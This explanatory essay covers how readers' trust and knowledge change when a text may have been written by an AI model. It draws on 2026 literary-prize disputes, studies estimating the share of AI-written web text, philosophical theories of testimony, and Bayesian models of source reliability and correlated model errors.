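# What Happens to Trust and Knowledge When Readers Cannot Tell Who Wrote Something

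## What does it mean to know who wrote a text?

The authorship of a text means who or what produced it, and readers rely on it all the time. They give more weight to a leaflet about drug doses if a pharmacist wrote it, and less to a glowing hotel review if the owner did. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a language model, which is a program that learns from very large amounts of text how to produce more of it. Since then anyone has been able to get fluent prose on almost any subject in seconds, and most readers cannot tell it from a person's. Philosophers have long argued about how people come to know things from what others tell them, and editors, teachers and prize juries now face a practical version of that question.

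A 2026 dispute over a literary prize shows most of the difficulties in knowing who wrote a text. In May, the Commonwealth Foundation named the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir the Caribbean winner of its Commonwealth Short Story Prize, and the literary magazine *Granta* published his story, "The Serpent in the Grove". Readers on social media soon pointed to stylistic habits that they thought were an AI model's. Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026) reports that many also shared results from detectors, programs that estimate from the words alone whether a person or a model wrote a text. *Granta* gave the story to the chatbot Claude, which concluded that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", according to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026). The magazine's publisher, Sigrid Rausing (2026), was less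 certain. She wrote that perhaps the judges had rewarded a piece of AI plagiarism, but "we don't yet know, and perhaps we never will know", and that the chatbot's criticism might itself reflect a bias.

The Foundation had judged the entries anonymously and without AI detectors. Its Director-General, Razmi Farook (2026), explained in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* that feeding unpublished fiction to such tools raised problems of consent and ownership, and that until something reliable was available the prize "must operate on the principle of trust". Over the next month, the Foundation questioned the regional winners about how they had worked and reviewed their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents, again without AI tools. On 22 June, Farook (2026) announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that the Foundation was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning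 stories". Nazir, who says he wrote six or seven drafts of his story, often dictating into his phone, then won the overall prize from 7,806 entries. *Granta* still ended its partnership with the prize.

Much the same thing happened in the autumn to Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, the Zimbabwean winner of the Caine Prize for African Writing. *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram, a leading AI detector, had flagged nearly all of his story. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reports that the prize's investigators then examined his drafts and timestamps, established that he had spent 27 hours on the story, and let the award stand.

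*Granta* and the Foundation reached opposite views of one story because *Granta* had the finished words, while the Foundation had some evidence of the story's **provenance**, meaning who or what produced it, from what material, and through whose hands it passed. Such evidence isn't proof, since a determined cheat could make up drafts afterwards. But it bears directly on how a text came about, and a reader of the printed page has none of it.

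### The questions inside "who wrote this?"

The accusers in these cases wanted to know whether a person or a model had written the stories. People can also mean other things when they ask who wrote something, and an everyday example shows the differences between several of them.

Suppose a health minister decides that hospitals will run clinics on Sundays. She tells her press officer, who types three bullet points and a waiting-list figure from a civil servant into the ministry's writing assistant. The assistant returns four paragraphs. The press officer rewrites one sentence, the minister reads and signs the result, and the ministry puts it on its website.

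A model wrote most of the statement and a person wrote one sentence, so it is a mixed text. The model was whichever one the software supplier was running that week, and the press officer may not know which. The press officer was at the keyboard, but the policy came from the minister and the figure from the civil servant. The ministry published the statement, and the minister answers for it. If the waiting-list figure turns out to be wrong, parliament will summon her, and saying that software drafted the statement will do little to excuse her.

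Which of these answers matters depends on why the reader is asking. A literary judge cares most about who chose the words. A voter wants to know whose decision it was and whom to blame, and someone tracing a systematic error through hundreds of documents would want the name of the model. A detector can at best help identify the source of the wording, and even then its results need care because wording can have several sources. WhosWho.mt's *Documentary evidence carries far greater weight* reports that another of the accused Commonwealth winners, a Maltese writer, objected that the software had flagged passages the editors had revised or added.

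Newspapers already supply real cases in which the answers diverge. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran a very large collection of articles through Pangram and then read some of them closely. In the *Calexico Chronicle* they found an article that the detector labelled human-written but which contained a quotation, about a grant for school grounds, that looked AI-written. The reporter had probably received it that way and may not have known. Opinion pieces under the names of senators, Nobel laureates and chief executives came up as partly AI-written; there the named person answers for the argument, whoever or whatever phrased it. At the far end was an outlet called the *Argonaut*, whose reporters turned out to be invented. Its articles had bylines and no one behind them. (Russell and colleagues stress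 that a flag is a detector's output and settles nothing about any individual writer.)

Whether someone stands behind a text matters because so much writing is **testimony**. Philosophers use the word for telling someone that something is so, in speech or writing, in a way that invites them to believe it. The minister's statement is her testimony about the Sunday clinics even though she wrote none of it. The *Argonaut*'s articles have the form of testimony, but the people who appear to give it do not exist. Fiction is mostly not testimony, and nobody was asking readers to believe in Nazir's grove. The disputed testimony in his case was the confirmation, required of each writer by the entry rules, that the story was their own original work. Whether a model can itself testify is a contested question that belongs with the theories of testimony.

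Knowing the author is also different from knowing whether the text is true. A distinguished professor can get a date wrong, and an unsigned notice at a bus stop can be right about the last bus. Russell and colleagues checked for invented facts or quotations in 100 articles that the detector had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. They found such errors in 41 of the AI-labelled articles and 5 of the human-labelled ones. The label was a useful warning in that sample, but as a verdict on accuracy it was wrong for the 59 AI-labelled articles in which the checkers found no such errors and for the 5 human-labelled articles in which they did.

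### What is old and what is new

Hidden authorship is much older than computers. Politicians have long delivered, and answered for, speeches that others wrote. Mary Ann Evans published her novels as George Eliot, so her readers did not know who had written them. Forgers have attributed texts to people who did not write them. In the Donation of Constantine, a Roman emperor supposedly handed the pope authority over the western empire. The papacy used the document for centuries before the scholar Lorenzo Valla showed in 1440 that its Latin was from the wrong period.

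In all of these cases, though, a person had to write the text, which limited how much of it there could be. The prose also carried some information about its writer, even an unknown one. Someone who produced four clear pages on kidney disease had spent at least an afternoon on them and had probably read something about kidneys. Language models remove the limit and most of that information. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by the digital marketing agency Graphite, describes the appeal to companies, which can generate an article instead of paying a person hundreds of dollars to write one. The person who orders the article doesn't need to know anything about the subject, and fluent prose no longer shows that anyone put effort into it.

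### How much published text is AI-written?

Estimates range from about a tenth to about a half, depending on which texts the researchers sampled. All of them rely on detectors, which produce both false positives and false negatives.

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center randomly sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the public web. The snapshots came from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that takes them regularly. The team ran the pages through Open Pangram, a freely available relative of the commercial detector. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages showed signs of AI authorship. Many pages in that snapshot are older than ChatGPT, and among pages with a publication date after its release, the share was 35%. According to Pew's methodology, only 10 to 15% of pages carry a date,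 and these are not a random subset of the web. The 35% figure is therefore based on at most about 1,500 pages.

Graphite looked only at articles. It averaged the results of three detectors on 55,400 English-language articles from the same archive, dated January 2020 to March 2026. Models had written most of the text in 35.9% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release and in 49.6% by the first quarter of 2025. The share has stayed near half since then, and was 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026. Graphite tested its detectors on articles written entirely by models, but not on model drafts that a person had reworked. In a 2022 report, the European police agency Europol expected 90% of online content to be AI-generated by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

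Russell and colleagues collected 186,507 articles from the websites of 1,528 American newspapers in the summer of 2025. Pangram flagged 9.1% of them, 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed. The data is now more than a year old, and the share has probably grown.

The largest estimate to date comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They ran detectors on 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages, then corrected the totals for the detectors' errors. To measure how often the detectors flag human writing, they used pages from before 2022, when almost any flag must be a false alarm. They estimate that about 24% of all pages, and 32.8% of English pages, were AI-generated in August 2026.

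| Study | Texts | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English web pages, July 2026 | AI-written or substantially AI-edited | 10% (35% of pages with a date after ChatGPT's release) |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Mostly AI-written | 49.9% |
| Russell and colleagues | US newspaper articles, summer 2025 | Wholly or partly AI-written | 9.1% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Web pages in all languages, August 2026 | AI-written or AI-edited, corrected for detector error | about 24% |

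The estimates differ partly because some mix old pages with new ones, as Pew's two figures show, and partly because they cover different kinds of pages. Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* points out that Pew's sample included forums, home pages and category pages, where people have little reason to use a model. Graphite included only articles and listicles.

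The definitions also differ, but that does not explain why Graphite's number is so much higher than Pew's. Pew's definition is looser because it includes pages that a person wrote and a model then substantially edited, which by itself should have made Pew's figure the larger one. The definition does matter in the newspaper study, where the figure falls from 9.1% to 5.2% when mixed articles are excluded.

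The hardest gap to explain is between Pew's 10% and the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues give for English pages a month later, because both teams used the same archive and the same main detector. If a detector flags a share *f* of all pages, catches a share *s* of AI-written pages and wrongly flags a share *e* of human ones, then the true AI-written share is (*f* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*). Pew's detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and Visokay and colleagues found that the same software caught about 72% of fully AI-written English text in tests. With those values, Pew's 10% becomes about 13%. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed about four in ten. If nearly all the AI-written text is on the remaining pages, 13% becomes about 22%. The rest of the gap may come from the cut-off score, because theirs flagged 4.5%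 of English-only pages from before 2022, which suggests that it was less strict than Pew's. A single percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the method behind it.

Visokay and colleagues also disagree with Graphite about the trend. Graphite finds that the AI-written share of new articles has been flat since early 2025, whereas Visokay and colleagues find that the share of all pages has risen faster since then, by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025 compared with 4.6 a year over the previous two years. If half of new articles continued to be AI-written, the share of all pages would keep rising for a while as new pages accumulated, but it would not obviously rise faster. People may now be using models to write kinds of pages that Graphite did not sample. Visokay and colleagues trace nearly four-fifths of the growth to the least-linked sites, which belong to small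 businesses, local organisations and private individuals. Their examples include a Louisville dog-walking service and a German hair salon.

Models therefore probably write a larger share of all text than of the text people read. Their share is 11.6% on the few hundred most-linked sites and 27.5% at the edge of the web, and Graphite reports that AI-generated articles mostly don't appear in Google's results. The pattern is similar in the newspapers, where 1.7% of articles were flagged at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Readers who come across such an article will seldom learn from the page that AI was used. Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found seven whose authors had disclosed any use of AI.

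## Why would it matter who wrote something, if the words are the same?

Publishers seldom disclose their use of AI, so readers might reasonably ask whether they are missing anything. Suppose a van and a bicycle collide at a junction, and a woman waiting at the bus stop sends the police a statement: "The van turned left across the cycle lane without indicating, and the cyclist had no time to brake." Someone who wasn't there asks a language model for a typical accident statement, and by chance it produces the same sentence. It seems obvious that a police officer should file the woman's statement as evidence and throw the other one away. But the words are the same, so what is the officer responding to?

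*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (TsviBT, 2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that how to interpret a text depends on the process that produced it. It rejects the view that this process makes no difference because readers only ever deal with the words. In the accident example, the woman's words carry information about what happened at the junction because she would have written something else if the van had indicated. The model would have produced the same sentence either way, since its output depends on how people usually describe accidents. Its sentence is therefore no better as evidence if it happens to be true.

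That is enough for an officer who knows which page came from whom, but readers often don't know. Philosophers have several theories of when a person may believe what someone else says. They developed these theories with human speakers in mind, and the theories differ on what a reader should do with a page that could have come from a witness or a machine.

### Reasons to trust

Reductionists think that a hearer needs reasons of her own before she believes what someone says. Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, traces the view to David Hume, who held that people credit witnesses and historians only "because we are accustomed to find a conformity" between testimony and reality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* defines the view as requiring that the hearer have positive reasons, not themselves based on testimony, for thinking the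 testimony reliable. She must also have no undefeated **defeater**, a reason that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. Learning from others then reduces to perception, memory and inference, because she hears the words, remembers how such reports have turned out before, and draws a conclusion.

Some reductionists require only evidence that people in general tend to say true things. Readers who grew up before 2022 got that evidence from texts written by people, and they now apply the same habits of trust to a mix of human and machine writing. Those habits may still serve them well if models are right about as often as people are, but readers can't tell from their past experience whether that is so.

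The contemporary philosopher Elizabeth Fricker thinks a hearer also needs reasons to believe that this speaker is reliable on this occasion. A hearer can meet that requirement when a friend says he has got a puppy, because she knows the friend and can go and see the dog. But the reader of an unsigned page has no speaker to assess. Fricker has used such a case, an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website, to argue that trust without reasons is gullible.

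A reader who can't tell who wrote something has to look for reasons to trust it in the text and its surroundings. Magnus (2025) argues in *On trusting chatbots* that chatbots undermine most of the checks people commonly use on claims they find online. Someone who can write like a physicist has usually learned some physics, but a model can produce the style without the knowledge. Readers also test a source on the parts of a subject they already know and then trust it on the rest. This works with a person because it would be a coincidence if the writer's knowledge ended exactly where the reader's does. But Magnus found that ChatGPT could explain inductive risk, a topic in the philosophy of science, quite well and then go badly wrong on the closely related James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, which it once attributed to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Agreement among several sources helps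 little if they are all chatbots. Readers still have good reason to reject a chatbot's claim if it is wildly implausible, but Magnus thinks that its being plausible is no reason to accept it.

Magnus was using a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and later models make far fewer mistakes of this kind. But readers of an unsigned page can't rely on that improvement, because they don't know which model wrote the page, or whether a model wrote it at all.

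A reader who doesn't know who wrote something may still be able to judge it from its context. Critics of reductionism point out that a traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel seems right to believe the answer, though she knows nothing about him. One reductionist reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Kenyon, is that she can draw on other information about the context. A reader can do the same with an unsigned timetable on a railway company's website, since passengers would soon complain if it were wrong. She has much less information about the context of an unsigned account of a street fight on an unfamiliar site, and a reductionist would have her suspend judgement about it.

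### Trust as the default

Anti-reductionists think this asks too much. Nobody has time to confirm more than a small part of what they have learned about history or medicine, and as C. A. J. Coady argued, anyone who tried would mostly be checking one person's word against another's. Small children learn from their parents without any track record to judge them by. Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, thought that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, with some sense of when not to. On this view, hearers are entitled to believe what they are told unless they have a reason to doubt the speaker or the claim.

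The best-known modern argument for this view is Tyler Burge's, which Graham (2016) reconstructs in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*. Intelligible speech is a sign of a rational source, because putting thoughts into words takes a being with beliefs and reasons. A rational source is in turn a sign of truth, because such a being forms mostly true beliefs in normal conditions. So intelligible speech is a fallible sign of truth. Lying is an obvious problem for this argument, because it can be perfectly rational. Burge answers that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of personal interest. A liar goes against this part of her own rationality, and the hearer may presume that a speaker is not lying until something suggests otherwise.

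Burge's argument is harder to apply if the writer may be a model. *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013) separates two things that Burge allows a hearer to rely on by default: her own understanding of the words, and the rationality of their source. Language models don't affect her understanding, but they make it doubtful that the source is rational. Burge does not require a human source. Graham remarks that the argument would cover a Martian or an intelligent blob, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, Burge later extended his account to computer-aided proof. A defender could say that the model is itself rational, or that the people whose writing it learned from are indirectly the rational sources. Neither reply is quite enough, because the argument also requires a source that presents what it takes to be true. A model will write a glowing hotel review on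 request without anyone having tried to report on a hotel.

Graham accepts the default but doubts that Burge can derive it from the nature of reason. Something can have a function without performing it reliably. The function of camouflage is to hide animals from predators, but predators may still eat most of the animals that have it. If Graham is right, people may believe one another by default because of contingent facts about human social life, and those facts can change.

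### Is widespread AI text a defeater?

Visokay and colleagues estimate that models wrote or edited about a third of English web pages. A reader who knows this might wonder whether she still has a right to believe an unsigned page without further reason to trust it.

In Burge's framework, as Graham explains it, the right to believe what others say rests on how reliable it is to accept it in normal conditions, including those in which humans evolved language and each person learned it. People can leave normal conditions without noticing, for instance by joining a group of habitual liars, and they keep the right until they have reason to suspect the change. Someone who has never heard of chatbots may therefore still have the right to believe unsigned web pages, while a better-informed reader has reason to think that conditions have changed. Hinchman also thinks that trust needs no positive evidence,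 but adds that evidence of untrustworthiness can count against a hearer who doesn't have it if she ought to have it. Such evidence would probably count against a news editor in 2026 who didn't know about chatbots.

It doesn't follow that the default has gone everywhere. The amount of AI text matters for a particular page only to the extent that a model might have written it, so it doesn't matter for a book printed in 1990. It makes a claim less credible only to the extent that models get such claims wrong more often than people do. Suppose, for illustration, that 25% of AI-written articles and 5% of human-written ones contained an invented fact. If a tenth of articles came from models, a reader who picked one at random would have a 7% chance of getting an article with an invented fact (0.1 × 25 + 0.9 × 5 = 7), compared with 5% if people wrote them all. If half came from models, the chance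 would be 15%. She might accept a 7% risk when checking a library's opening hours.

Possible AI authorship weakens the accident statement much more. A model can be right about libraries or kidneys because it learned from true things people wrote about them, but nobody had written about that junction on that morning. Unless somebody supplied the facts, a generated account has no connection with the event, so a serious chance that the statement was generated without them removes much of the reason to believe it. Widespread AI text therefore gives readers a strong reason to distrust unsigned reports whose value depends on somebody having been there. It gives them only a weak reason to distrust text about facts already on record, though that reason grows with the share of AI text and its error rate.

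A reader who can no longer believe a report by default has to look for positive reasons to believe it, as a reductionist would have done from the start, but does not thereby have a reason to disbelieve it. New evidence can also remove a defeater. In the case of the accident, a phone call to the woman at the bus stop might be enough.

### Giving one's word

On the theories discussed so far, knowing the author helps a reader judge how likely the words are to be true. Defenders of the assurance view think this leaves out what is special about being told something. Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement. He argues that a speaker openly takes responsibility for the truth of what she says, and that this makes her words a reason to believe it. A fingerprint is evidence that someone was in the room even if he left the print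 by accident, whereas an assurance has to be deliberate.

Hinchman describes telling as an invitation to trust. The speaker intends the hearer to gain a reason for belief simply by recognising that she is offering him one. In one of Hinchman's examples, Stephen wants Anna to realise that she has been cruel to her mother, but he wants to avoid a row, so he says, as if to himself, that some of the remarks seemed a bit cruel. Anna now has evidence of what he thinks, but because he hasn't told her anything, she has no special right to demand that he back it up.

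Writing can be telling too, and Hinchman mentions a journal's readers among the people someone may be addressing. The writer of an anonymous leaflet can still invite her readers' trust, though they will struggle to hold her to account. If a model produced the page and nobody adopted it, nobody invited the reader's trust, even if it looks as if someone did. Hinchman considers a man who mishears a woman saying "Pass me a spoon" and thinks she has told him that it's noon. Even if he had good grounds for thinking so, he would not gain the entitlement that comes from being told, because she never gave him her word that it was noon. A reader who mistakes the generated accident statement for a witness's is in the same position.

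The assurance view gives a clear answer to the puzzle of the identical texts, and it also suits mixed text. In the earlier example, a model worded most of the health minister's statement about Sunday clinics, but she signed it and will answer for it, so on this view she has told the public about the clinics.

The view also helps explain why an author wrongly accused of using a model feels wronged. Hinchman thinks that refusing to take a speaker's word slights her, unless the doubt is about something else, such as whether her watch still works after she banged it against a lamp-post. Readers who suspect that a model wrote a page may feel that they are doubting the page and insulting nobody, but to the person who wrote it, this looks much the same as being doubted herself.

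Critics question whether a speaker's assurance supports a listener's belief in the way this theory claims. In Jennifer Lackey's example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman named Evelyn eavesdrops as one friend tells another that the ice cream shop is open. Nobody has assured Evelyn of anything, but if she knows as much about the speaker as the friend does, her belief seems just as well supported. If so, the speaker's reliability supports both beliefs. Taking responsibility would still matter, since people who expect to answer for their words have a motive to be careful, but only as one cause of reliability among others. Many online readers are in Evelyn's position, reading posts and messages that the writer meant for someone else.

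### The reliability of the statement

Lackey's own theory requires a speaker to be in fact a reliable reporter, but not to believe what she says. Her best-known example is Stella, a creationist teacher who has read the textbooks on evolution without believing them. Stella tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. Lackey argues that the children come to know this from Stella, who does not know it herself because she doesn't believe it. The theory also requires the hearer to have some reasons of her own for relying on the speaker. Those reasons can be much weaker than reductionists demand, as long as they make it not irrational to accept what the speaker says.

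Of the four theories, this one most easily accommodates machines. A model may believe nothing and still, like Stella, pass on what reliable people have written. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, points out that Lackey herself excludes machines from testimony because she thinks people acquire testimonial beliefs only from persons, who have intentions and motives. But that restricts what counts as testimony, and the case of Stella still suggests that a source can give its audience knowledge without believing what it passes on.

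Authorship still matters. Stella's pupils know that she is their teacher, which gives them some reason to rely on her. The reader of an unsigned page may have no such reason, and can't tell whether its source is reliable. Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook that appears to be written in English and to report that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the notebook and no reason to believe it, and critics of default trust think she would be irrational to accept what it says. Readers of an unsigned web page are better placed because they know a good deal about websites, but the less they know about who or what produced the page, the closer their position is to the finder's.

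### Is AI output testimony at all?

TsviBT thinks a model's output is not an assertion, because people who assert something stake some reputation on it, which lets others keep track of how reliable they are, and open themselves to questions and correction. Nobody does this for a model's output. Questions matter because they can reveal that separate claims share a source. In the essay's example, David thinks Alice deserves to be ostracised because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, but Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve. David can discover this only by tracing the accusations back, which he couldn't do if they came from text without a source.

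These objections apply fully to text that nobody takes responsibility for, but less well to text that somebody adopted without writing it. The minister stakes her reputation on her statement, and parliament can question her about it. But she may be unable to explain why it says "most patients" where her notes said "many", since nobody decided on the change, and that is a real loss. TsviBT replies that anyone who had investigated a subject thoroughly could write something better than the model's text. That may often be true, but it is a complaint about quality. TsviBT also concedes that the objection weakens the more a person reworks the draft.

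Freiman starts from the observation that people do learn things from machines that talk. Standard theories have no place for this, he argues, because they assume a speaker who has intentions, whom others can judge as responsible or irresponsible, and whom they can trust in a sense that goes beyond relying on a bridge. He therefore proposes a separate category, AI-testimony. A person gains knowledge in this way if four conditions hold:

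- the system's output states a proposition, or allows the person to infer one;
- an AI generated the output and an algorithm delivered it, with no other human directly involved;
- the person experiences it in much the same way as testimony from a human;
- the proposition is true.

A virtual assistant that reports vaccination figures from World Health Organization data would qualify. A recorded station announcement or a phone reading out a text message from the owner's brother would not, because no AI generated the content. Freiman holds the people and institutions behind the system responsible for its output, but leaves open how to divide that responsibility among them.

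The definition doesn't require the system to be reliable, so a model's lucky true answer would count as a source of knowledge, which few philosophers would accept. It also leaves out many of the hard cases. The condition about human involvement excludes the minister's statement, because a press officer edited it, and arguably any article that someone had a model write and then posted online. Freiman's category fits a conversation with a chatbot, whose user usually knows what she is talking to, far better than it fits an unsigned page.

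Other philosophers have used the term "quasi-testimony" for machine utterances that resemble testimony but lack something essential to it, such as a speaker who is open to moral and social sanction. Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios producidos por IA*, find the term inadequate for generative AI, because they see testimony as a practice that makes sense only among people who share social norms. A patient may reproach a doctor who misses a common disease, but nobody feels let down in that way by a faulty speedometer. The paper draws on Bernard Williams, who argued in 1973 that a machine cannot be insincere, since a mismatch between its internal state and its output would be a breakdown. Language models don't fit this argument well, because one can write a false product review while working as designed. But the insincerity then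 lies with the person who ordered the review, which if anything supports Álvarez and Espinosa's case. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, instead accepts AI testimony and argues that the term "quasi-testimony" is unnecessary.

If AI output is not testimony, it may be more like an instrument reading. Drivers rely on a speedometer because the manufacturer has tested it and it usually works. On this account, a reader needs to know how often a given model is right about a given kind of question. A reductionist would ask much the same about a person. Magnus explains that this is hard to find out because a chatbot's accuracy varies with the topic and the wording of the prompt, and its makers may change it between uses. Someone reading an unsigned page also does not know which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all.

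Deciding whether AI output counts as testimony does not settle when people may believe it or who answers for it when it is wrong. Fricker has called automated station announcements "fake testimony", but, as Freiman notes, she thinks that a passenger who discovers that no human is speaking still has her grounds for believing them.

### What readers can check without an author

Whether an argument is good does not depend on who wrote it. Logicians call it the genetic fallacy to reject a claim merely because of where it came from, and accepting a claim merely because an authority made it can also be a fallacy. *The Ad Verecundiam Fallacy And Appeals To Expert Testimony* (2006) argues that Burge's theory cannot adequately separate legitimate appeals to authority from fallacious ones. Someone might conclude that readers should ignore who wrote a text and judge it by what it says.

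Two identical mathematical proofs deserve the same treatment, because a proof can be checked without knowing who wrote it. Suppose an unsigned page proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Multiplying together all the primes on any finite list and adding one gives a number that leaves a remainder of one when divided by any prime on the list. Its prime factors must therefore be missing from the list, so no finite list can be complete. A reader who follows these steps knows that the conclusion is true, even if a model or a habitual liar wrote them. If a proof is too long to follow by hand and someone has put it into a suitable formal language, she can have a computer check it. Authorship matters almost as little for a sum she can redo or an argument whose premises she already accepts.

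A proof is different from a report that a proof exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example from David Owens in which someone proves a theorem and tells a friend that it is true. According to one theory, the friend's belief rests on the prover's reasoning, even though he hasn't seen it. If no person or machine did the reasoning, then on this theory his belief lacks that support. Most prose mixes argument with report. An article arguing for a lower dose of a drug may reason impeccably from the results of a trial, but the reader can't tell from the article alone whether the trial took place. She can follow a citation to the original paper, but she then depends on whoever counted the patients.

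The accident statement contains no reasoning for her to check. It is valuable because the woman was at the bus stop. Police can compare it with camera footage, but if the footage is clear they hardly need the statement. There is usually no footage of personal experience. If a patient writes that a drug gave her nightmares, other people can look for similar complaints, but they can't inspect her nightmares. TsviBT counts personal stories and introspection, along with expert opinion, among the things that hearers find hard to verify. A generated account of the nightmares might resemble many true ones even though no patient had them.

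Some expert judgements can be checked. Álvarez and Espinosa mention a boy who saw 17 doctors about chronic pain and received an accurate diagnosis only after his mother entered his medical records into ChatGPT. Doctors can test a proposed diagnosis with examinations and scans, so its origin is a poor reason to ignore it. But patients also act on judgements they cannot test, such as a dermatologist's view that a mole looks harmless and can wait a year. They have to rely on who looked at the mole and how many moles that person has seen.

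A promise depends on its author in another way, because it is only a promise if someone is bound by it. J. L. Austin, whom Hinchman quotes, compared promising with telling someone that you know something. In both cases, other people may rely on the speaker, and the speaker may be responsible if they are harmed as a result. "We will refund you within 30 days" commits a shop that puts its name to the sentence, even if a model drafted it. If the same sentence appears on a page that nobody takes responsibility for, a customer who relies on it has nobody to ask for the refund.

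## How much is a text worth as evidence when its author is unknown?

A reader who doesn't know who wrote a text can still learn something from it, but usually less than if she knew. A simple probability model shows roughly how much less. Suppose she has heard that the council may close the town's swimming pool, and thinks there is an even chance that it has decided to. She then finds a web page reporting the closure. How far should that change her mind?

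The answer depends on how much likelier the source was to make the claim if it is true than if it is false. A reliable source, such as a reporter who sits through council meetings, might report the closure with probability 0.9 if the council had decided on it and 0.1 if it hadn't. An uninformative source would report it with probability 0.5 either way. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability as

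*bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

where *b* is the reader's starting probability, *t* is the chance that the source makes the claim if it is true, and *f* is the chance that it does so if the claim is false. With *b* at 0.5, a report from a source she knows to be reliable takes her to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%. A report from an uninformative source leaves her at 50%.

If she can't tell which kind of source she is reading, she has to average over both. When the two are equally likely, the chance of seeing the report is 0.7 if the claim is true (half of 0.9 plus half of 0.5) and 0.3 if it is false, so her confidence should rise from 50% to 70%. If only one source in ten is reliable, the chances are 0.54 and 0.46, and her confidence should rise only to 54%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several philosophers who have used Bayesian models to explain how a hearer can gain positive reasons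 to believe a speaker, and a rise to 54% gives the reader such a reason, though a very weak one.

Either a person or an AI can write an uninformative text. A model that has the council's minutes may be very reliable, more so than a person repeating a rumour. The proportion that matters is the share of texts that are uninformative, not the share of authors, since one person with a model can publish a thousand pages.

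Some sources are worse than uninformative ones. A property developer who wants the site might announce the closure whatever the council had decided. If half of the possible sources were like him and half were reliable, the report would leave the reader 63% confident of the closure instead of 70%, because someone who always makes a claim is more likely to have written a given report of it than an uninformative source is. Not knowing the source also weakens the evidence for surprising claims. If the reader had started at 1%, a report from a known reliable source would raise her confidence to about 8%, and one from a source equally likely to be reliable or uninformative would raise it to about 2%.

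### Copies and witnesses

The reader might check other pages. Agreement between them is most useful if they are **independent sources**, which did not get the claim from each other or from a common origin. If three reliable reporters each found out about the pool separately, the chance that all three would report the closure is 0.9³ = 0.729 if it is true and 0.1³ = 0.001 if it is false. Their agreement raises her confidence to about 99.9%. If two of them copied the first, the copies add no evidence and her confidence should stay at 90%.

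| Chance that each source is reliable | Belief after one report, or any number of copies of it | Belief after three independent reports |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 70% | 93% |
| 10% | 54% | 62% |

A reader often won't know whether the pages are copies. If she thinks copying and independence are equally likely for three reliable sources that agree, she should be about 94% confident in their claim. That is slightly below the midpoint between 90%, the figure for copies, and 99.9%, the figure for independent sources, because copies always agree and independent reporters sometimes don't. The agreement therefore raises the probability of copying from 50% to 58%.

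Many websites republish Wikipedia's articles, so they cannot confirm what Wikipedia says. Magnus (2009), in *On Trusting Wikipedia*, compares checking several websites with asking a second doctor about a diagnosis, which helps if the first doctor made an unusual mistake but not if both relied on the same faulty test. Fallis (2008), in *Toward an Epistemology of Wikipedia*, thought that readers could recognise a word-for-word copy fairly easily. Magnus was less confident, because Wikipedia's text changes and a year-old copy may no longer match the current article.

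Language models make copies much harder to recognise. Someone can ask a model for twenty accounts of the pool closure in different styles, and no two need share a sentence. The accounts look like the work of twenty witnesses, but a reader who knew that one person had requested them all would count them as one.

### When different models agree

Pages written by different companies' models may be less independent than they seem. The companies train their models on much of the same text and by similar methods, so the models may share mistakes even if nobody copied anything.

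The usual argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is right more than half the time and all vote independently, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. Three independent voters who are each right with probability *p* produce a correct majority with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which is 97.2% when *p* is 90%. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading advice from language models, includes a proof that the majority becomes less accurate as voters' errors become more correlated. In this example, its accuracy falls steadily from 97.2% when the correlation is 0, meaning that one voter's mistakes have no bearing on another's, to 90% when the correlation is 1, meaning that all three always err together and the majority is no more accurate than a single voter.

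Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that when models voting on an answer share a tendency to err, the majority's error rate never drops below a fixed minimum, however many models vote. In their mathematical model, if each voter is right 90% of the time and the correlation between their underlying tendencies to err is 0.5, that minimum is about 3.5%.

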